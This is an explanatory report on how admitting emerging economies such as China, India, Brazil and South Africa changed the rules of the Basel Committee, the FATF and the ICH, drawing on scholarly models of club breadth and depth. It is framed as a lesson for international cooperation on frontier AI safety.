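# How admitting developing countries changed the standards of international rule-making clubs, and what that suggests for frontier AI safety

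## What the three clubs do and how a standard can change

A standard-setting club is a small group of national regulators that writes rules that its members promise to apply and many non-members copy. Bank supervisors, drug regulators and officials who fight money laundering work through such clubs because banks, medicines and criminal money cross borders more easily than national laws do. A few rich countries founded the best known clubs between 1974 and 1990 and ran them largely by themselves for years. The clubs later admitted emerging economies, meaning middle-income countries such as China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Governments now face a similar choice over frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time. A small group of countries has begun to work together on its safety.

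### Three clubs

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a set of rich economies, created the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (BCBS) at the end of 1974, after the failure of the West German bank Herstatt had disrupted banking and currency markets. According to its own history, the committee first sought to ensure that no bank's foreign branch escaped supervision. Its best-known work began with a 1988 accord on capital, now known as Basel I. Capital is, roughly, the owners' money in a bank, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. The accord set minimum capital at 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. Basel II replaced the accord in 2004, and Basel III followed after the 2007–09 financial crisis.

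The committee expects its members to apply these rules in full to their internationally active banks, and members may set stricter ones. Since 2012 it has reviewed members' rules against its own standards and reported on their progress twice a year. A member that falls short faces little more than embarrassment, because the committee cannot impose fines.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began at the Paris summit of the G7 in July 1989, as a temporary body to keep drug money out of banks. It had 16 members: the seven summit countries, the European Commission, and eight others, all of them rich. According to FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), an anniversary history, the members agreed 40 Recommendations within a year. Under these, governments should make money laundering a crime and require banks to find out who their customers are. Governments must pass the laws, which banks,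 casinos, estate agents and lawyers then have to follow.

The FATF has the strongest enforcement tools of the three clubs. In a mutual evaluation, a team of experts from other countries reviews a country's laws against money laundering and how well they work. A country with serious gaps that agrees to fix them under monitoring goes on a public list, known as the grey list. For the worst cases, the FATF asks all countries to apply extra scrutiny to business with that country or to take counter-measures. By February 2019, it had reviewed 81 countries and publicly named 69 of them. Of those 69, 44 had come off the list after reforms.

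The third club, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), includes industry as well as regulators. Drug regulators and associations of research-based drug companies from the United States, the European Union and Japan founded it in April 1990. It writes technical guidelines on matters such as how to run a clinical trial and how to lay out an application for a new medicine, so that companies need not repeat the same trials for each country. It had nearly 70 guidelines by 2021, according to its *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021). In 2015 the ICH became an association under Swiss law and opened its membership to more regulators.

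The EMA, the EU's medicines agency, explains in *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* that regulators in the ICH adopt the guidelines and should then put them into effect. The ICH has nothing like the FATF's list, but in 2019 it had an outside firm survey how well regulators were applying the guidelines, and published the results. SBE News (2025) reports that a regulator must already apply three basic guidelines before it can join, so the ICH's leverage comes at admission.

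### From a subject to a national law

All three clubs make standards in much the same way, starting with the choice of a subject. At the Basel Committee, members decide the work programme under the general direction of the central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee the committee. Each FATF president, always an official from a member country, proposes priorities for his or her term, and the plenary (the full meeting of members) approves them. At the ICH, a management committee recommends topics to the assembly of all members.

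A working group of experts then writes a draft, and the ICH divides the process from there into five steps. At Step 1 the experts agree on a technical text. At Step 2 all members, including industry, agree on the text, and then the regulators alone adopt it as a draft. At Step 3 the regulators put the draft out for public comment and the working group considers the responses. The regulators adopt the final guideline at Step 4, and each country puts it into effect at Step 5. The process is slow. The ICH issued a draft of its revised guideline on stability testing, which concerns how long a medicine keeps, in April 2025. The final version came out on 26 November 2026, as RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* reports, and regulators can only now start to implement it.

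The BCBS *Charter* requires public consultation on a banking standard, normally for 90 days. The committee publishes the replies unless the sender asks for confidentiality, then decides by consensus. The ICH also seeks consensus and votes if it can't reach it, but only regulators may vote on guidelines. An adopted text has no force in a country until that country writes it into its own law or regulations. The 1988 capital accord gave countries until the end of 1992 to do this. The last step is peer review, in which officials from other members look at what a country has done.

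Non-members can take part in some of this work. They can answer consultations like anyone else. The Basel Committee also gets their views early through a consultative group of non-member supervisors, and lets some attend working groups as observers. The ICH opened its expert groups to regulators from other regions in 2011. The FATF's nine regional bodies, whose members are mostly countries outside the FATF, attend its plenary as associate members. All 205 jurisdictions in the FATF's network may comment on a draft evaluation of any country.

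When a non-member comments on a draft, the club only has to read the comment. A member helps choose the subject, which is settled before any consultation opens, and its experts have a right to take part in writing the first draft. Most importantly, a member can refuse to agree. Where a club works by consensus, one persistent objector can hold up a text, or consent to it in exchange for a clause it wants.

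Members can also hold office. South Africa held the FATF presidency in 2005–06, Brazil in 2008–09 and China in 2019–20. At the ICH, regulators from China, South Korea and Singapore were elected to the management committee in 2018. Brazil's regulator, ANVISA, won a seat later and expected it to bring more say in writing guidelines, according to Citeline's *Brazilian Regulator Wins Place On ICH Management Committee*.

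A country needs enough staff to use these formal rights. A typical FATF meeting runs for seven days, with over 700 officials working through some 180 papers. A finance ministry with two specialists in money laundering cannot follow that, whatever its formal status. Membership also brings obligations. Basel members promise to adopt the standards on a timetable and to submit to review, while a country outside the committee can adopt only the parts it likes.

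### Why countries follow rules that bind nobody

Lawyers call international rules of this kind soft law. They are not legally binding and work through peer review, reputation and access to markets. Under the BCBS charter, the committee's decisions "do not have legal force". Soft law occasionally becomes binding. In March 2019, for example, the United Nations Security Council turned one FATF principle, that countries must make all financing of terrorism a crime, into binding international law, the first time it had done so with an FATF standard.

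Countries with no say in the rules still adopt them, which needs explaining. The best evidence comes from banking. *Navigating global banking standards in developing countries* (te Velde, 2019) summarizes a research project that combined statistics on about 100 countries outside the Basel Committee with interviews and other evidence from eleven case studies in Africa, Asia and Latin America. About 125 countries had Basel I in place by 2005. Of 100 non-member jurisdictions in a later survey, 90 had adopted Basel II at least in part or were doing so, and 81 had started on at least one part of Basel III.

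Those counts somewhat overstate adoption of the committee's rules, since a country is counted if it adopts just one piece. Fewer than a fifth of non-members adopted the parts that let banks measure risk with their own models. The researchers found what they called "mock compliance" in Angola, Nigeria and Vietnam, and Ethiopia had not adopted Basel II or III at all.

Countries adopted the rules mainly because politicians wanted to show foreign investors that the country was open for business, and because some countries wanted to help their own banks expand abroad. Nigerian banks, for instance, championed the rules at home because adoption made it easier for them to open in other countries. Peer pressure and advice from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank also played a part, though global banks and international lenders pressed less directly than scholars had assumed.

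Countries have less choice about following the money-laundering standards. Foreign banks watch the FATF's lists, and a listed country may find that trade costs more or that these banks will not deal with it. In 2015 the FATF examined the terrorist-financing laws of nearly 200 jurisdictions. By its own count, 96 countries then passed new legislation, though that year's terrorist attacks gave many governments reason enough to act without the review. Even so, no Basel review has comparable reach.

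The incentive to follow the ICH's guidelines on medicines is probably commercial. A company that has tested a drug according to the guidelines can use the same data wherever regulators accept them, and a small country that requires its own tests may have to wait longer for the drug.

### Five measures of change

"Did the standard change?" is too coarse a question to ask about a club that has let in new members. Five things can change, and they need not move together:

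- How strict a rule is. In 1996 the FATF made it compulsory for banks to report suspicious transactions, something 19 members had already required by 1994.
- What exemptions it has. The FATF lets countries ask for lighter checks on basic accounts where the risk is low, which helps poor customers without identity papers.
- Which subjects the club takes up. The FATF added terrorist financing to its work after the attacks of 11 September 2001.
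- How widely countries adopt the rules, as with the 125 that had Basel I by 2005.
- How members are checked. FATF members began in 1991 by reporting on themselves, and since 2013 evaluators have judged whether a country's system gets results as well as whether its laws are in order.

Exemptions come in several forms. A national discretion clause lets each country choose how, or whether, to apply part of a standard. A transition period gives some countries or firms extra time before a rule applies to them. Proportionality means lighter requirements where the risk or the institution is small.

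A rule can get stricter on paper while its exemptions grow. Suppose a bank has lent $100 million to small firms, and these loans count at full value. With a minimum capital requirement of 8%, it needs $8 million of capital. If the minimum rises to 10% but the country gives these loans a weight of 75%, so that only $75 million counts, the bank needs just $7.5 million. These numbers are invented, but te Velde notes that the Philippines has adjusted the weights on loans to smaller businesses.

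Consensus makes it likely that a standard will combine a higher minimum with exemptions. A government that cannot stop a higher minimum, or does not want to be seen trying, can ask for an exemption instead, and the governments that want the higher minimum have a reason to grant it. This applies equally to founding members, the mostly rich countries that set up a club, and to new members, those it admitted later. Exemptions may also lead more countries to adopt a standard, since they make it easier to accept. So a longer list of exemptions does not by itself show that new members weakened a standard. Judging that also requires knowing who asked for each exemption, who uses it, and whether those countries would have applied the standard without it.

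### Who joined, and when

The table shows when emerging economies became full members. The FATF dates come from its own chart, which uses plenary years that span two calendar years and ends in 2019, when Indonesia was still an observer. The Basel Committee (2009) announced its first round of new members in March 2009. Global Custodian's *The Basel Committee Invites New Members From G20* lists the second round, which CFR's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision* also places in 2009. *ICH Offers Updates on New Members, Progress on Guidelines* (Brennan, 2017) covers Brazil's entry to the ICH, and FDAnews' *China Joins ICH as Full Regulatory Member, Pledges to Implement Guidelines* covers China's.

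| Club | Date | Emerging economies admitted |
|---|---|---|
| FATF | 1990–91 | Turkey |
| | 1999–2000 | Argentina, Brazil, Mexico |
| | 2002–03 | Russia, South Africa |
| | 2006–07 | China |
| | 2009–10 | India |
| | 2015–16 | Malaysia |
| Basel Committee | March 2009 | Brazil, China, India, Mexico, Russia |
| | Later in 2009 | Argentina, Indonesia, South Africa, Turkey |
| ICH | November 2016 | Brazil |
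| | 2017 | China |
| | 2020 | Turkey |
| | 2021–24 | Argentina, Egypt, Jordan, Mexico |
| | November 2025 | Nigeria, South Africa |

Among the richer newcomers, South Korea and Saudi Arabia joined all three clubs, and Singapore and Hong Kong joined the Basel Committee in its second round. The biggest gap is at the ICH, where India's regulator was still an observer in 2021. By June 2026 the ICH had 25 members and 43 observers, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026). No low-income country appears in the table.

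## What outsiders complained of and what scholars expected from admitting them

No emerging economy had a seat on the Basel Committee while it wrote Basel II. The committee announced in September 1998 that it would revise the 1988 accord, published drafts in June 1999 and January 2001, and agreed on the final text in 2004. Its members came from thirteen rich countries. A consultative group of thirteen other countries, Russia and China among them, met every two months to comment on the work but had no part in the decisions.

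### The case against Basel II

Most of the complaints concerned how Basel II changed the measurement of loan risk. Basel I had applied the same risk weights to every bank. Basel II let large banks estimate the risk of their loans with their own models, while other banks used standard weights tied to credit ratings. Models need specialist staff and years of data, so this option suited large banks in rich countries. Lall's *Reforming Global Banking Standards* cites the committee's own 2006 estimates that capital requirements would fall by as much as 26.7% for banks with the most advanced models and rise by 1.7% for banks on the standard weights.

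Emerging economies objected in writing to the 2001 draft. The Reserve Bank of India warned of a "significant increase" in capital charges for emerging-market banks. The People's Bank of China thought the draft mainly served large, complex banks in the Group of Ten. In 2002 five large emerging markets protested at a closed meeting in Cape Town, and the committee's chairman, William McDonough of the New York Federal Reserve, accused them of trying to "derail the whole process". The rules on credit risk hardly changed between the 2001 draft and the final text.

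A rise of 1.7% is less than the Indian comment suggests, though it is an average and some banks would have fared worse. The complaint about competition was stronger, because a bank in Mumbai would need slightly more capital than before, while a foreign rival with approved models might need a quarter less.

Exclusion can't explain all of this. Small American banks and Japanese regional banks made the same objection in 2001 and also lost, although their governments had seats on the committee. Lall argues that the large banks won because they were the first to lobby it.

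Griffith-Jones and Persaud (2003) made the outsiders' case most fully in *The Political Economy of Basle II and Implications for Emerging Economies*. They thought that Basel II carried the "hallmarks of capture", meaning that regulators had come to share the views of the large banks they regulated, but admitted that this might be impossible to prove. Their evidence was indirect. They argued that regulation should be toughest on the largest banks, yet Basel II gave those banks the biggest reductions in capital requirements.

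Their best example concerns small German firms. German officials and bankers feared that Basel II would make loans to these firms too expensive. After intense lobbying, the committee cut the capital requirement on loans to firms with annual sales under €50 million by about 10% on average, compared with loans to large companies. The justification was that small firms are less likely than large ones to get into trouble at the same time.

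Griffith-Jones and Persaud showed that the same argument held for loans to developing countries. Between 1993 and 2002, interest margins on large bank loans, a rough measure of default risk, had a correlation of 0.37 between rich regions but only 0.14 between rich and developing regions. They then used ten years of data to simulate two loan portfolios, one with only rich-country borrowers and one that also included borrowers from developing countries. Unexpected losses, which capital is meant to absorb, were almost 23% higher in the rich-country portfolio. Yet the committee gave no capital discount for loans to developing countries.

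The simulation supports a discount for a bank that lends in both kinds of country, but not for one that lends mainly to emerging markets, where share prices tended to fall together in a crisis. The lack of a discount is hard to explain by capture, since large international banks would have gained from one. It fits better with a simpler explanation, which the paper also offers, that small German firms had a government on the committee to argue for them and borrowers in developing countries did not.

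They proposed changing the committee's membership. A committee of the ten largest economies would bring in China, India, Brazil and either Mexico or Russia, though some small European countries would have to leave. Failing that, the committee could keep its members and add India, China and Brazil. They expected the newcomers to counterbalance the big banks, which would make the financial system more stable as well as fairer.

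### Why no rival club appeared

Some emerging economies tried to influence the rules from outside. In November 2000 eleven senior figures from emerging markets, including Manmohan Singh, who later became India's prime minister, met in Seoul as the Emerging Markets Eminent Persons Group. They took part as individuals, and the Ford Foundation funded the group. The group's *Rebuilding the International Financial Architecture* (2002) summarizes the 33 recommendations in its report of October 2001. The group wanted emerging economies to be properly represented in the bodies that set financial standards, and wanted the standards to be flexible in timing and scope. It also warned that revising the Basel accord should not push banks towards shorter loans to emerging markets.

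The report had little impact, according to Walter's *Emerging Countries in Global Financial Standard Setting* (2019). Around the same time, EMEAP, a forum of Asia-Pacific central banks, suggested creating its own alternative to the Basel Committee but did not do so. In trade and development finance, by contrast, dissatisfied emerging economies did set up other institutions.

One possible reason countries did not set up a competitor to the Basel Committee is that a standard becomes more useful as more people use it, so a new one cannot compete even if its rules are better. This is true of the message formats banks use to send each other payments. But Walter points out that Basel rules are much looser and leave countries a lot of choice, so they have less reason to stick with a common standard. He thinks the committee's consultations with regional groups may have been enough to keep countries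 from setting up a competitor.

Some non-members, such as Nigeria, had adopted Basel rules to help their banks expand abroad. An Asian standard would have meant little to a supervisor in London, however well it suited Asian banks. It also wouldn't have saved its users much trouble, because non-members could already adopt the parts of Basel II they liked and ignore the rest. Non-members were complaining about who wrote the rules, which only membership could change.

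### The case for staying small

Some scholars gave the founding members a respectable reason to refuse new entrants. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argued that international groups that start small and grow later tend to achieve deeper cooperation than those that start large. In their model, countries differ in how much cooperation they want, and the members vote on one policy for everyone. Reluctant countries pull the vote towards less cooperation, so a club cooperates more deeply if it starts with its keenest members.

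An invented example with bank capital shows the problem. Three countries with no common rule want minimum capital requirements of 8%, 9% and 10% of risk-weighted assets, and each will accept any minimum up to its own figure but nothing higher. If they decide by consensus, the minimum is 8%. If a fourth country that wants 4% joins before they write the rule, the minimum falls to 4%.

Under a two-thirds majority rule, the three countries would agree on 9%, because two of them accept it. With the fourth country present, a proposal needs three votes and the result is 8%. The newcomer therefore lowers the agreed figure by one percentage point under majority voting, compared with four under consensus, which is how the Basel Committee decides.

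Members may set stricter rules than the minimum, so a country that wants a 10% capital requirement can keep one at home even if the common minimum is lower. But its banks would still lose business to foreign banks that hold less capital, which is why it wanted a common rule. Its own banks will then press it to lower the requirement.

If an 8% minimum is already in force when the fourth country joins a club that decides by consensus, the newcomer can block an increase but cannot lower the minimum without the others' agreement. Admitting reluctant countries is therefore most dangerous when a club takes up a new subject or wants to tighten an old rule, as the Basel Committee did in 2009.

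Downs, Rocke and Barsoom propose admitting a country once its preferences have moved. Suppose the fourth country stays outside at 4% for ten years. Its banks expand abroad, it suffers a banking crisis of its own, and it comes to want 8%. If it joins then, the minimum remains 8% and applies to four countries. If it joins earlier, when it wants 6%, it can hold any new rule to 6%. But while it waits, the country does less than it might have done and has no say in the rules that its banks meet abroad. A club can also make a candidate show that its preferences have moved, as the ICH does when it requires regulators to apply three guidelines before they join.

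### Letting members promise different things

This argument assumes that every member must follow the same policy. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, found that the loss disappears if members may take on different obligations.

His example is three countries that share a sea. Two care about pollution and the third doesn't. The third wants to keep polluting but has no reason to want the other two to pollute more, so those two gain nothing by relaxing their own limits to attract it. They can keep strict limits for themselves and give the third a generous limit that is still below what it emits now, and all three are better off.

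Gilligan also proved this in a formal model. Each country has a preferred level of pollution for itself, z, and wants the others to emit nothing. If it emits x, its loss is (x − z)² plus the sum of the squares of the others' emissions. One country proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each member, and the treaty takes effect only if every invited country accepts. In his numerical example, four countries would choose to emit 1 and a fifth would choose 2.

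If the four sign a treaty without the fifth, the proposer emits 0.465, its three partners emit 0.333 each, and the fifth keeps emitting 2, for a total of about 3.47. If all five sign, the fifth cuts only to 1.34, but the three partners cut to 0.11 each and the total falls to about 2.18, even though the proposer's emissions rise to 0.514. The partners cut more because the fifth country's reduction makes the treaty worth more to them, so the proposer can ask for more in return.

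The capital example changes in the same way if the fourth country joins with an exemption that lets its banks hold only 6% capital. Suppose it accepts because its banks may then open branches in the other three countries. For simplicity, suppose also that every country sets its requirement at the lowest level the rules allow, and that the fourth would stay at 4% outside the club.

| Arrangement | Three founding members | Fourth country | Average |
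|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth country stays outside | 8% | 4% | 7% |
| It joins and one rule applies to all | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| It joins with an exemption | 8% | 6% | 7.5% |
| It joins after it has come to want 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

The table leaves out a drawback of exemptions, which is that founding members may qualify for them too, because clubs usually write them in general terms, for instance for countries with a certain type of bank. If the founder that wanted 8% uses the exemption and drops to 6%, the average goes back to 7%, the same as if the fourth country had never joined. Founders do win concessions, as Germany did in Basel II.

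Gilligan's result depends on the rule that every country must accept the treaty. His fifth country would be better off outside it, polluting freely while the others cut back. It can't do this in the model, because if one country refuses, there is no treaty for anyone in that round. Real clubs have to make staying out unattractive by other means, such as the FATF's lists. Gilligan also concedes that the old trade-off remains where the purpose of an agreement is a single policy, as with a common currency.

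That concession applies differently to the three clubs. The ICH comes closest to a single policy, since a drug company saves money only if regulators accept the same data. Capital rules can differ somewhat between countries, although banks then complain of unfair competition. Money laundering is more like the polluted sea. A country with tight controls wants tight controls everywhere else, and has little reason to loosen its own just because a newcomer's are weak.

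Timing may matter as well. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that the trade-off exists when a large group first negotiates a trade agreement, because its members want such different things. They expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. All three clubs had been making rules for years before they admitted more than a few emerging economies.

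### Why seats might not matter

Other scholars thought the arguments over membership overlooked where power came from. In the online magazine Cato Unbound (2007), the political scientist Daniel Drezner summarized his book *All Politics Is Global*, which argues that the governments regulating large markets write the rules. In 2007 that meant the United States and the European Union. He argued that a rule will work internationally if those two agree on it, but that the world splits between two sets of rules if they disagree, as they did over genetically modified crops.

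Smaller countries can block a decision in one organization, but the large powers then take the issue elsewhere. When the UN's telecommunications agency proved an obstacle on internet governance, the United States and the EU turned to a new private body, ICANN, which manages domain names. Developing countries won a public health exception to patent rules at the World Trade Organization in 2001, and the United States responded by signing bilateral trade deals with stricter patent terms.

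Drezner explains the financial clubs in the same way. Strict rules would have been expensive for banks in developing countries, and those countries could delay decisions in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, so the large powers worked through small clubs. This makes it odd that the clubs later admitted more countries. If exclusion was useful, we would expect the founders to admit new members only when they expected little resistance or could settle the important points somewhere else first.

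Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, looked at how rules spread from the main financial centres. The United States usually changes a rule for domestic reasons, which narrows the choices open to other countries. What happens next depends on whether those countries gain by copying the rule and whether the United States suffers if they don't. If they gain, market incentives are mostly enough to spread the rule. If they don't and the harm is serious, the large centres apply political pressure and create international bodies to help. Money laundering fits the second case, because a small financial centre can make money by asking its clients few questions. Simmons concluded that most harmonization in the 1980s and 1990s was closer to imposition than to negotiation.

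Both theories are hard to reconcile with some of the facts. Walter notes that the United States failed to adopt Basel II, which it had helped to write. He also finds little evidence that investors reward countries for following Basel standards. Market sizes change too. By the end of 2018, Asian banks held $8.5 trillion in international assets and American banks held $3.3 trillion. Drezner's theory can easily account for this, since it implies that China should gain influence as its market grows, whether or not it has a seat.

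### What to look for

None of these scholars used the five measures of change, so some of the entries below extend their arguments.

| Measure | One rule for all (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom) | Different obligations (Gilligan) | Market size (Drezner, Simmons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness | Falls, or stops rising | Holds or rises for founders | Follows what the US and EU agree |
| Exemptions | Few, since the rule itself gives way | More, mainly for new members | Mostly those that large markets want |
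| Subjects | Contested ones drop out | More, as reluctant members take a lighter share | Little change, or the real decisions move elsewhere |
| Adoption | Wide, but of a weak rule | Wider, with uneven obligations | Depends on access to large markets |
| Checks on members | Lenient | Firm, but fitted to each member's promises | Firm for small markets, lenient for large ones |

If Griffith-Jones and Persaud were right, admitting developing countries should also have led to tougher rules for the largest banks and some recognition of the benefits of lending to those countries.

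Clubs tend to admit countries whose economies have grown, so it will often be hard to tell whether a new member's influence comes from its membership or its market size. Any influence that China gained after joining could come from either. Small new members are a better test. China and South Africa have both been on the Basel Committee since 2009, and by Walter's figures China's economy was more than 38 times the size of South Africa's in 2019. If South Africa or Argentina obtained a clause that the large powers did not want, market size would be a poor explanation. India allows the reverse test at the ICH, because it had a large drug industry but was still not a member in 2021.

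## The FATF admits emerging economies while its rules tighten, 2000 to 2012

The FATF began to admit emerging economies in earnest at the same time as it began to blacklist non-members. In its 1999–2000 plenary year it admitted Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, as part of an enlargement it had launched the year before. In June 2000 it published a list of 15 countries and territories whose defences against money laundering it considered too weak. Russia was on that list but became a member in 2003, along with South Africa. China joined in 2007 and India in 2010. The FATF rewrote its Recommendations in 2003, making them much stricter, and again in 2012.

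### The blacklist

The FATF's list of "non-cooperative countries and territories" was based on criteria for bad practice, so meeting a criterion counted against a country. When the FATF added Ukraine in September 2001, it found that Ukraine met ten criteria and partly met seven more. Ukraine lacked an efficient system that required banks to report suspicious transactions, and its rules did not clearly distinguish money laundering from tax evasion or from moving legally earned money abroad.

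A listing put pressure on a country mainly through banks. Under Recommendation 21, FATF members asked their banks to give special attention to business with the listed places. If a transaction had no obvious economic purpose, the bank had to look into its background and keep a written record. Payments from a listed country therefore took more work to handle than payments from elsewhere. If a government still did nothing, the FATF could call on its members to take counter-measures, such as closer surveillance and reporting of all transactions with the country.

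In September 2001 there were 19 jurisdictions on the blacklist, none of them among the FATF's 29 member governments. The FATF also reviewed its members, and had just finished a second round of mutual evaluations, but it did not put them through the blacklisting process.

By October 2000, seven of the 15 places on the first list had already passed new laws, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Not so non-co-operative now*. The FATF's president, José María Roldán, said it would be premature to remove any of them, because the FATF wanted to see the laws at work first.

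### Russia's three years

Russia was on the list with Nauru, Niue and the Cook Islands, and for a year it did not pass the law that the FATF wanted. In June 2001 the FATF said its members would take counter-measures against Russia, Nauru and the Philippines if they did not pass significant legislation by 30 September. Russia passed a law against money laundering on 6 August and amended its criminal code. On 7 September the FATF withdrew its threat against Russia but kept the country on the list until it put the law into practice (FATF, *Developments in Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories*, 2001).

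The law took effect on 1 February 2002. In April the government gave a new Financial Monitoring Committee the powers of a financial intelligence unit, an agency that collects and analyses reports of suspicious transactions. The government also told firms how to send those reports. In June the FATF (2002) said it would invite Russia to submit a plan for carrying out the law, and in October it took Russia off the list.

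Russia then became an observer, which let it attend meetings. Money Laundering Bulletin's *Four good, two bad* quotes the committee's chairman, Viktor Zubkov, as telling the news agency TASS, "Next June we shall become a full-fledged member of that organization." The FATF's team had not yet evaluated Russia and was not due in Moscow until March 2003. The FATF admitted Russia on 20 June 2003, after what it called a positive outcome to the evaluation.

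Zubkov may have been boasting. But if his confidence was justified, the evaluation was more of a formality than the entry rules imply, and the main obstacle had been getting off the blacklist.

It is difficult to separate the effect of the threat from that of the prospect of a seat. A year on the blacklist had not been enough to produce a law, while the ultimatum produced one in about six weeks, so the threat of counter-measures seems to explain the law best. The prospect of membership may explain why Russia went on to do more than the minimum. It certainly became an active member. In October 2004 a new regional body against money laundering, the Eurasian Group, was founded in Moscow on Russia's initiative. (Russia's later suspension, in 2023, had to do with the war in Ukraine.)

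### What a country had to do to get in

The FATF does not admit every country that follows its rules. A candidate must also be strategically important. *The participation of low and middle-income countries*, published by U4, a research centre on corruption, describes this in terms of a large population, a large economy or a developed banking sector, along with adherence to global financial standards. A tiny state such as Nauru would be very unlikely to qualify, however good its laws became.

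The candidate's government also has to make a political commitment. In 2002 South Africa committed to endorsing the Recommendations, undergoing two mutual evaluations and playing an active part against money laundering in its region. It would attend as an observer from October 2002 and become a full member after a satisfactory first evaluation. The FATF has since made the process more formal. A minister must now sign the commitment, and the FATF's president leads a visit to check that the country can reach a satisfactory standard within three years. FATF guidance particularly emphasises five Recommendations, on criminalising money laundering and terrorist financing, checking customers, keeping records and reporting suspicions.

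The table gives the dates for Russia, South Africa, China and India.

| Country | Observer from | Member from | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Late 2002 | June 2003 | About 8 months |
| South Africa | October 2002 | June 2003 | 8 months |
| China | February 2005 | June 2007 | 28 months |
| India | November 2006 | June 2010 | 43 months |

China was the FATF's 32nd country member, South Korea became the 33rd in 2009, and India was the 34th. Central Banking's *Chinense membership of FATF* calls China the 34th member because it also counts the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council. India's Department of Economic Affairs counts only countries and calls India the 34th country member.

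The later candidates waited longer, probably in part because the standard had risen. Evaluators examined Russia and South Africa before the FATF adopted its stricter text in June 2003, and China and India afterward.

### China and India join with gaps

China was a controversial candidate for FATF membership. Many specialists regarded it as a haven for money launderers, according to the trade report *FATF invite for China*, and in late 2004 a European regulator described its part in international efforts as "minimal". The FATF still invited China, which passed its first law against money laundering in 2006 and issued more detailed rules on 11 June 2007, 18 days before the FATF announced China's admission.

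China's grades were poor. Civic Research Institute's *FATF Mutual Evaluation of China Finds Rapid Progress, But Significant Deficiencies* (2007) reports that China complied fully with eight of the 49 Recommendations (40 general ones and nine special ones on terrorist financing), largely or partly with 32, and not at all with nine. The United Kingdom, evaluated at about the same time, complied fully with 24. FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of China* also found that prosecutors seemed reluctant to treat money laundering as a separate offence.

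The FATF found China's evaluation acceptable even though China had failed some of the most important Recommendations. China proposed what the FATF called a detailed programme of further work, and the FATF admitted it on that basis, as China Daily's *China joins FATF anti-money laundering body* (2007) reported. Because of the failures, China had to report on its progress at each of the FATF's three plenaries a year. In October 2008 the plenary let China move to annual reports, according to the FATF's *Follow-up Report to the Mutual Evaluation Report of China*.

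India's arrangement had firmer dates. Evaluators visited in November and December 2009, and the plenary adopted their report on 24 June 2010 and admitted India the next day. India joined with a three-part action plan, with deadlines of 30 June 2010, 31 March 2011 and 31 March 2012. It finished the first two parts on time, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Discussion on India´s Progress in the Financial Action Task Force Plenary* (2011), a government release, and an FATF team that visited in April 2011 acknowledged this. The FATF published another progress report on the plan in June 2013, more than a year after the final deadline.

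These plans resemble the bargain in Gilligan's model, in which a reluctant country joins on easier terms, except that the easier terms were temporary. India got extra time, but the Recommendations stayed the same. Founding members such as France could not claim India's deadlines, though they could have used an exemption written into the standard.

During those years two of the largest countries in the world could vote on rules that they did not yet follow, and the FATF had given up the chance to make them comply before joining. Observers expected membership to help China's banks expand abroad, so the FATF might have been able to demand more before admitting China. But it could keep checking China only if China stayed in the process, and a member had to report three times a year.

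### A second tier for everyone else

Most developing countries take part through the FATF's nine regional bodies, such as those for the Caribbean, West Africa, and Asia and the Pacific. These bodies evaluate their own members against the FATF's Recommendations, train evaluators and help governments draft laws.

As associate members, the regional bodies may attend the plenary and join the FATF's working groups. Under the FATF's principles for working with them, they should also see its documents, including confidential ones. The principles state that the FATF depends on the regional bodies as much as on its own members in setting standards. But the plenary decides by consensus of the members, which in effect gives each member a veto. Barbados can comment through the Caribbean body but, unlike Brazil, cannot block a Recommendation.

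FATF members develop the standards, while regional bodies endorse them, promote them and participate in developing them. U4 found little public information about how that participation works in practice. A United Nations office on Africa found that a lack of funds and technical skill often held the regional bodies back. In 2019 the African Union Commission noted that South Africa was still the only African country in the FATF, and that some African countries did not belong to a regional body either.

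This arrangement gave the FATF's standards very wide adoption while limiting the number of countries with a veto. It also let a few new members link the FATF to their regions. South Africa had promised to do this as a condition of entry, China made a similar promise in 2005, and Russia went further by starting the Eurasian Group, which became an associate member of the FATF in June 2010.

### The Recommendations from 1996 to 2012

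The three versions differ most in who has to follow the rules and in how they treat risk.

| | 1996 | 2003 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes behind the laundered money | Serious crimes, as each country defined them | A specified list | A specified list |
| Who must check customers | Banks and other financial firms | Also casinos, estate agents, dealers in precious metals and stones, lawyers, accountants, and firms that set up companies and trusts | Much the same |
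| Terrorist financing | Not covered | Eight special Recommendations from 2001, and many of the general ones | Part of the main 40 |
| Shell banks (banks with no physical presence) | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Risk | Little mention | Extra checks where risk is high | Each country must first assess its risks |

The changes in 2003 were the most demanding. Besides the new professions, FATF's *New Anti-Money Laundering Standards Released* (2003) lists closer checks on politicians and other prominent officials, and on accounts that banks hold for foreign banks. Countries also had to make sure that the authorities could promptly find out who really owned a company. This was a lot to ask of a poor country, because supervising every lawyer and estate agent is much harder than supervising a few dozen banks.

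The 2012 revision merged the special Recommendations on terrorist financing into the main 40 and added measures against the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The new Recommendation 1 requires each country to assess its risks and direct its effort accordingly. A government must do more where the risk is high but may do less where it is low. This allowed lighter rules for small accounts, which later became important to poorer countries.

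### Which changes came from new members

The FATF's 2003 standard was far stricter than the previous one, even though Argentina, Brazil and Mexico had been members for three years and each could have blocked it. This does not fit the model in which reluctant newcomers weaken a common rule. One explanation is that the FATF had picked countries that were willing to promise compliance, which is roughly what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommend.

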